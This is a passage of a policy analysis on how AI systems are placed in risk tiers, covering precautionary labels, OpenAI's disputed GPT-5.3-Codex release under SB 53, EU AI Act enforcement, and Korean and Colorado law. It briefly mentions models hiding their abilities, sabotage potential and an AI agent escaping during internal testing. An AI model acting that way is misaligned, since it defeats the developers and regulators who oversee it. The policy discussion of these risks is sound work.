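Developers sometimes apply a higher tier because they cannot rule out that a model belongs there. Anthropic did this in May 2025 by releasing Claude Opus 4 with its stricter biology protections before deciding whether the model needed them. A developer can also meet a requirement of a higher tier without placing its model in that tier. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 was below a research threshold but published a report on its potential for sabotage anyway, because ruling the threshold out had become "more subjective than we would like".

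The case for precaution is strongest when the possible harm far exceeds the cost of safeguards. If a model has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, and the safeguards would in that case prevent harm worth 100 times their cost, their expected benefit is five times their cost. A developer that has already accepted the cost of safeguards also has less reason to argue over an ambiguous test.

Assigning a model a higher risk level as a precaution still has drawbacks. Filters block some legitimate questions from biologists, and monitoring takes money and staff. A government also cannot tell from a precautionary label whether the model has a dangerous ability or its developer is merely unsure. A company could use such a label to put off finding out indefinitely.

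In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that the company's own framework required at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting against its developer's intentions, for example by hiding its abilities.

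OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and it believed that this one could not. It told Fortune it was confident that it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding seems to be public.

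It is hard to say who was right without a court examining the full framework and test results. OpenAI's interpretation is sensible because a model that cannot act alone for long has fewer chances to cause this kind of harm. But OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence and could have clarified it before the release. If companies can resolve every ambiguity in their own favour afterwards, SB 53's duty to comply with a framework will do little to constrain them.

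The complaint was possible only because OpenAI had chosen the higher label. If OpenAI had rated the model below "High", the disputed requirement would not have applied, and outsiders would have had to challenge the test results instead. This gives developers a reason to avoid precautionary labels, even though a safety law should encourage them. Developers could reduce the problem by stating in their frameworks which safeguards apply when they use a tier only as a precaution.

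## Who settles a dispute, and which rules produce fewer

No regulator or court has publicly decided whether OpenAI misread its own safety framework. In the EU, the AI Act at least specifies who settles disputes over an AI system's tier.

### How an authority overrules a provider

Suppose the recruitment software company claims the Article 6(3) exemption, and a rejected applicant complains that the tool ranks people. Under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 80*, the case could go through five steps:

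1. A market surveillance authority with "sufficient reason" to consider the tool high-risk must evaluate it, using the four exemption conditions and the Commission's guidelines.
2. If the authority finds that the tool is high-risk, it must order the company to comply with the high-risk rules, and can set a deadline.
3. If the tool is also in use in other countries, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states.
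4. The company must correct every copy it has sold in the EU. If it misses the deadline, it faces a fine, and the authority can restrict or withdraw the tool.
5. If the authority establishes that the company misclassified the tool "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements, the company faces a fine for that too, even if it corrects the tool on time.

The guidelines do not bind courts, but Article 80 requires authorities to use them, so the guidelines will probably determine the outcome of most cases that never reach a judge.

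The fine for circumvention depends on intent, which is hard to prove. An authority might find a sales presentation that contradicts the technical documents, or an email about avoiding the high-risk tier. Without such evidence, the company's written assessment is a good defence. In its July 2026 comments on the draft guidelines, the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry wanted companies that document their systems honestly to be able to rely on their own assessment, with sanctions only for deliberate misrepresentation. Article 80 already limits the circumvention fine in this way. But the Commission cannot let a company keep a wrong classification, even one made honestly, because the authority has to order a correction once it finds that the system is high-risk.

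Article 80 also has a gap, because it covers only providers that claim the Article 6(3) exemption. It does not cover a provider that argues its tool's use is not on the list, or that its component is not a safety component. An authority could still use its general powers to fine such a provider for breaching the high-risk duties. But the gap gives providers another reason to argue that their tools are unlisted, besides avoiding the written assessment and the public register.

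Article 80's review procedure has applied since August 2026, but the classification rules it refers to apply only from December 2027, so authorities have nothing to review under it until then.

### When national authorities disagree

A company can sell the same tool in 27 countries, and the authorities in any of them may evaluate it. Suppose the company refuses to correct its recruitment tool, and on 1 March 2028 the French authority bars sales in France and notifies the other member states. The Italian authority considers the tool exempt. Under the text of Article 81 reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the Italian authority has three months to object. If it does, the Commission must consult the French authority and the company, and decide by 1 September whether the French measure was justified. If the case concerned a banned practice, the objection would be due within 30 days and the decision within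 60.

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 81*, all member states must restrict the tool if the Commission finds France's measure justified, and France must withdraw the measure if the Commission finds it unjustified.

The procedure is better at correcting a strict authority than a lenient one, because it begins with a national measure against a product. If the Italian authority had examined the tool first and taken no action, the French authority would have had no measure to object to and would have had to open its own case. And if the company had obeyed the French order, Italy's disagreement would never have reached the Commission under Article 81.

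### Systems built on the provider's own model

The European Union's Omnibus gives some disputes to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The Office alone supervises a system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

If OpenAI sold a recruitment tool built on its own model, the AI Office would therefore review the tool's tier. If a startup sold a nearly identical tool built on the same model, a national authority would review it instead. A national authority would also review the tier if a supermarket became a provider by repurposing OpenAI's general assistant to rank applicants.

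The rule based on who made the model has exceptions for products under the Annex I safety laws, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. Because of these exceptions, a dispute over a system's category can also become a dispute over who decides it. The emergency triage chatbot, if sold by a model developer, would be supervised by the AI Office as a listed use but by a national authority as a medical device. The two could disagree about its category, with each defending its own jurisdiction.

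A national authority that suspects a violation by a company under the AI Office's supervision can send the Office a reasoned request. The Office has four months to say whether it will act, and must give reasons if it won't.

During an investigation, the company can offer commitments, such as removing a ranking feature. The Office can make them binding and close the case. This is quicker than a formal finding, but it may leave the legal question open for other providers with similar products. The Office must publish these decisions and its findings of non-compliance, but Article 80 does not require national authorities to publish theirs.

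The Commission will write the guidelines, apply them to the systems the AI Office supervises, and settle conflicts between national authorities. That should make its decisions more consistent, but a company that thinks the Commission misread the Act in its guidelines will have to persuade a court.

### When a court could rule

A company can challenge the AI Office's decisions at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. It can challenge a national authority's decision in a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice what the Act means.

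The Court registered the SCHUFA case in 2021 and ruled in December 2023. If an authority reclassifies a recruitment tool in early 2028 and a national court refers the case later that year, a ruling on what "materially influencing" means is unlikely before 2030. Providers would probably have to classify their systems without one for at least two years.

Some questions could reach a court sooner. The ban on inferring emotions at work already applies, so an employer could litigate the safety exception now. The Commission can already enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and a developer could challenge a decision to put its model in the systemic-risk tier.

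### South Korea's advance answer

South Korean firms can ask the government whether an AI system is "high-impact" before they sell it. The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, puts extra duties on systems in this category, which is roughly equivalent to the EU's high-risk tier. Firms must first review their own systems. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, they can then submit a description to the Minister of Science and ICT and ask for a determination.

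Companies were wary of this procedure before it began. MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (2025) reports that the ministry named it among five parts of the draft decree that drew significant public comment. *New sweeping AI law leaves tech industry unsure, unprepared* (2025), a press report, describes doubts about whether the country had enough experts to judge the requests and about what standards they would use. It also cites a survey of 101 AI startups in which only 2% were preparing concrete plans for the law.

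Firms have asked for help, and Digital Today's *MSIT publishes casebook for AI Basic Act help desk* reports 552 consultations in about ten weeks. Staff dealt with 262 immediately by telephone and answered most online questions within a day on average. But the ministry's figures cover consultations of all kinds and do not show how many firms requested a formal determination.

The number of questions fell from 132 in the first week to 44 in the ninth, which the ministry took as a sign that firms understood the law better. Firms may also have felt less urgency. The US International Trade Administration reports that South Korea is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year. According to Chambers and Partners' *Doing Business In* (2026), even after that, a firm that breaks the high-impact rules faces a fine only if it ignores a corrective order, and the maximum is 30 million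 won (roughly $20,000). With penalties this small, a firm has little reason to seek a formal answer it might not like.

Korea's experience so far is therefore decent evidence that companies want quick, informal advice, but it provides almost no evidence about whether formal rulings reduce disputes.

### Colorado's abandoned high-risk tier

Colorado passed a high-risk AI law in May 2024 and replaced it two years later, before it applied. The original law covered systems that made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, a "consequential decision", such as one about a job or a loan.

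People argued about these definitions from the start. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado's AI Task Force Warns of Compliance Challenges* reports that when Governor Jared Polis signed the law, he issued a statement asking legislators to refine key terms. Industry groups put clearer definitions first among their demands in Champoux's *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (2024). In its *Report and Recommendations* (2025), the state's Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force considered agreement on "consequential decisions" achievable, but found firm disagreement over "substantial factor" and could not recommend a change.

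Besides definitions, the task force was split over developers' duty of care and the exemption for small businesses. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes industry warnings that the costs would drive technology companies away. Then xAI challenged the law in court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. Polis signed the replacement law on 14 May.

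The new law drops the "high-risk" label. It also drops impact assessments and risk-management programmes, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The main duties now are to tell people about the technology and, if a decision goes against them, to explain the technology's role and let them correct their data. They can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision where that is commercially reasonable.

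These duties apply to technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines this as output that is a "non-de minimis factor", or more than a trivial one, and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or constraining. Incidental and clerical uses do not count. The bill thus sets a minimum level of influence, which the EU's recital 53 does not if read literally, but it does not give that minimum as a number. It is more definite about chatbots, and excludes them if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and their usage policy forbids such use. The Commission has addressed that question only in a draft paragraph.

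The dispute is now over the term "non-de minimis". In August, the attorney general's office asked for views on a low and a high threshold for it, according to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). The October draft included a presumption about when technology has a material influence. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked the state to narrow the presumption to match the statute. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

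*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that, as of 20 November, Colorado's law was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators removed the law's heaviest duties and rewrote its central definition, but the two sides still disagree about what that definition covers.

### Rules, standards and how often people use them

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow explained the choice between rules and standards in "Rules versus Standards" (1992). Legislators can ban driving above 55 miles an hour, which is a rule, or driving at an "excessive speed", which is a standard. They decide what a rule means in advance, but leave a judge or official to decide most of what a standard means after the event.

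A simple rule is easy to predict but fits some cases badly. Under a speed limit, a careful driver who goes too fast on an empty road breaks the law, while a reckless one who stays under the limit in fog does not. A standard can fit both cases, but drivers have to guess how a court will apply it. Legislators can make a rule fit better by adding exceptions for weather and traffic, but then drivers have more to learn.

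Kaplow's main point concerns cost. Writing a good rule takes more work than writing a standard, but the work happens once. Drivers, lawyers and judges have to work out what a standard means every time it matters. If a detailed rule costs R more to write and saves s each time someone applies it, it becomes cheaper after n uses, where

n × s > R

Suppose a detailed rule on recruitment software costs €2 million more to write and saves €2,000 in legal advice per classification. It pays for itself after 1,000 classifications, which providers across the EU could plausibly reach within a few years. Ten frontier developers that each release five models a year make only 50 classifications annually, so a rule for them with the same cost and savings would take 20 years to pay for itself. Even if it saved €20,000 per classification, it would take two years, and changes in the technology might have made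 it outdated by then.

Kaplow's argument therefore supports detailed rules for common products and standards for frontier models. The AI Act partly follows this pattern. "High-impact capabilities" is a standard, and the compute threshold is a rule that developers can use to judge when the standard is likely to apply. But the Act also uses a standard, "materially influencing", that thousands of ordinary providers will have to apply.

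### Five ways to reduce disputes

Legislators have several alternatives to the current approach. In the table, "too low" means an AI system lacks duties it should have, and "too high" means it has duties it doesn't need.

| Option | Wrong classifications | Main cost | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding advance rulings | Fewer in both directions, if firms describe systems honestly | Authority's staff time | A selective description |
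| Higher tier unless the firm rebuts it | Fewer too low, more too high | Compliance or evidence for rebuttal | Staying just outside the default |
| Duties that rise in steps | Perhaps as many, but smaller | Learning more tiers | Claiming the lowest step |
| Duties on developers, not models | Fewer at large firms; small firms' risky models may be too low | Duties even for harmless models | Moving work to a separate company |
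| Lists regulators can update quickly | Fewer as technology changes | Repeated rechecking | Lobbying the regulator |

Advance rulings would help most when the facts are clear but the law is uncertain. However, an authority would have to rule before customers use the system, and how they use it may determine its tier. A ruling that a CV database has no material influence on hiring decisions could protect the provider even if recruiters never look beyond the first ten search results. The authority could let a ruling lapse if the facts turn out differently, but that would give the provider less certainty.

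Rulings also need staff. The appliedAI Institute for Europe counted 2,451 uses of AI at German startups. If the startups requested rulings on a tenth of these, and each ruling took an official a week, the work would occupy more than five people for a year. Colorado's legislature budgeted $46,190 and four-tenths of a post for its new law. Publishing anonymised rulings would reduce the work, since later applicants could rely on earlier answers.

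Uses listed in Annex III already fall in the higher tier by default, but a provider can decide for itself that the exemption applies. A stricter version would require the provider to convince an authority before selling, which is close to what Parliament wanted in 2023. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry objects even to the existing order of the tests. It argues that companies see the high-risk label before the exemption, which may discourage smaller firms from using AI at all. The objection is much stronger against a default that only an official can lift, because the provider of a harmless interview scheduler might wait months for approval while a large competitor's lawyers secured approval sooner.

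Gradual duties make each classification mistake matter less. Suppose a firm with €10 million in turnover faces a maximum fine of €300,000 and would withdraw its product if caught. If the high-risk duties cost €280,000, the chance of reclassification has to exceed 93% to deter the firm from claiming the lower tier. If legislators divide the duties into four steps of €70,000 each, a chance of about 23% is enough to deter it from claiming one step too low. But a firm that claims the lowest step still saves the full €280,000, so gradual duties work only if authorities can easily spot a firm that greatly understates its risk.

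More steps also mean more boundaries to argue about, as American banks showed when they clustered below new thresholds in 2019. In Colorado, lighter duties also did not end the dispute over who owed them.

Rules addressed to developers replace hard questions about a system with easier ones about a company, such as its revenue or its spending on computing. They work poorly for recruitment or credit software, where a firm of ten people can harm as many applicants as a large one. They also miss small developers with dangerous models, such as one distilled from a competitor's model.

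Lists that can be updated quickly suit both kinds of AI, within limits. The Commission can already update Annex III, the exemption conditions and the compute threshold through delegated acts, but Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. Colorado gave its attorney general a similar power to adopt presumptions, examples and "objective indicators" of material influence. Firms could reasonably complain that officials would be deciding who is subject to the law, and that a product's category might change while it was being developed. Fixed update dates and a notice period would answer part of this complaint but make updates somewhat slower.

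### What would suit frontier models

Rules for frontier models should probably start with duties on the developer, because few companies develop these models and they are easy to identify. Such duties can also cover risks that arise before release, including the escape of an AI agent during internal testing. They would suit AI-accelerated research too, where the risk comes from how the company works as a whole.

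The rules would still need a way to cover dangerous models from smaller companies. The Commission can do this by designating individual models, but MetLife's case showed that a regulator may have to defend each designation in court.

A default to the higher tier would work better here than for ordinary software, because frontier developers can afford to produce the evidence to rebut it and a missed danger could do great harm. It would also remove the penalty for caution that OpenAI may have faced after its precautionary classification.

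Advance rulings are feasible with so few applicants, but they would have to expire quickly because a ruling on one version of a model is little help in classifying the next version, or the same version after more reinforcement learning. Updates by delegated act may also be too slow on their own, since a six-month objection period can last longer than a model stays at the frontier. The Commission could respond to new capabilities faster by designating models individually, and then use delegated acts for patterns that persist.

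All of this depends on officials who can judge the developers' evidence. A developer that wants to rebut the default will choose which tests to show, and an official who cannot repeat them must largely trust the results. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but adds "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the money is not guaranteed.
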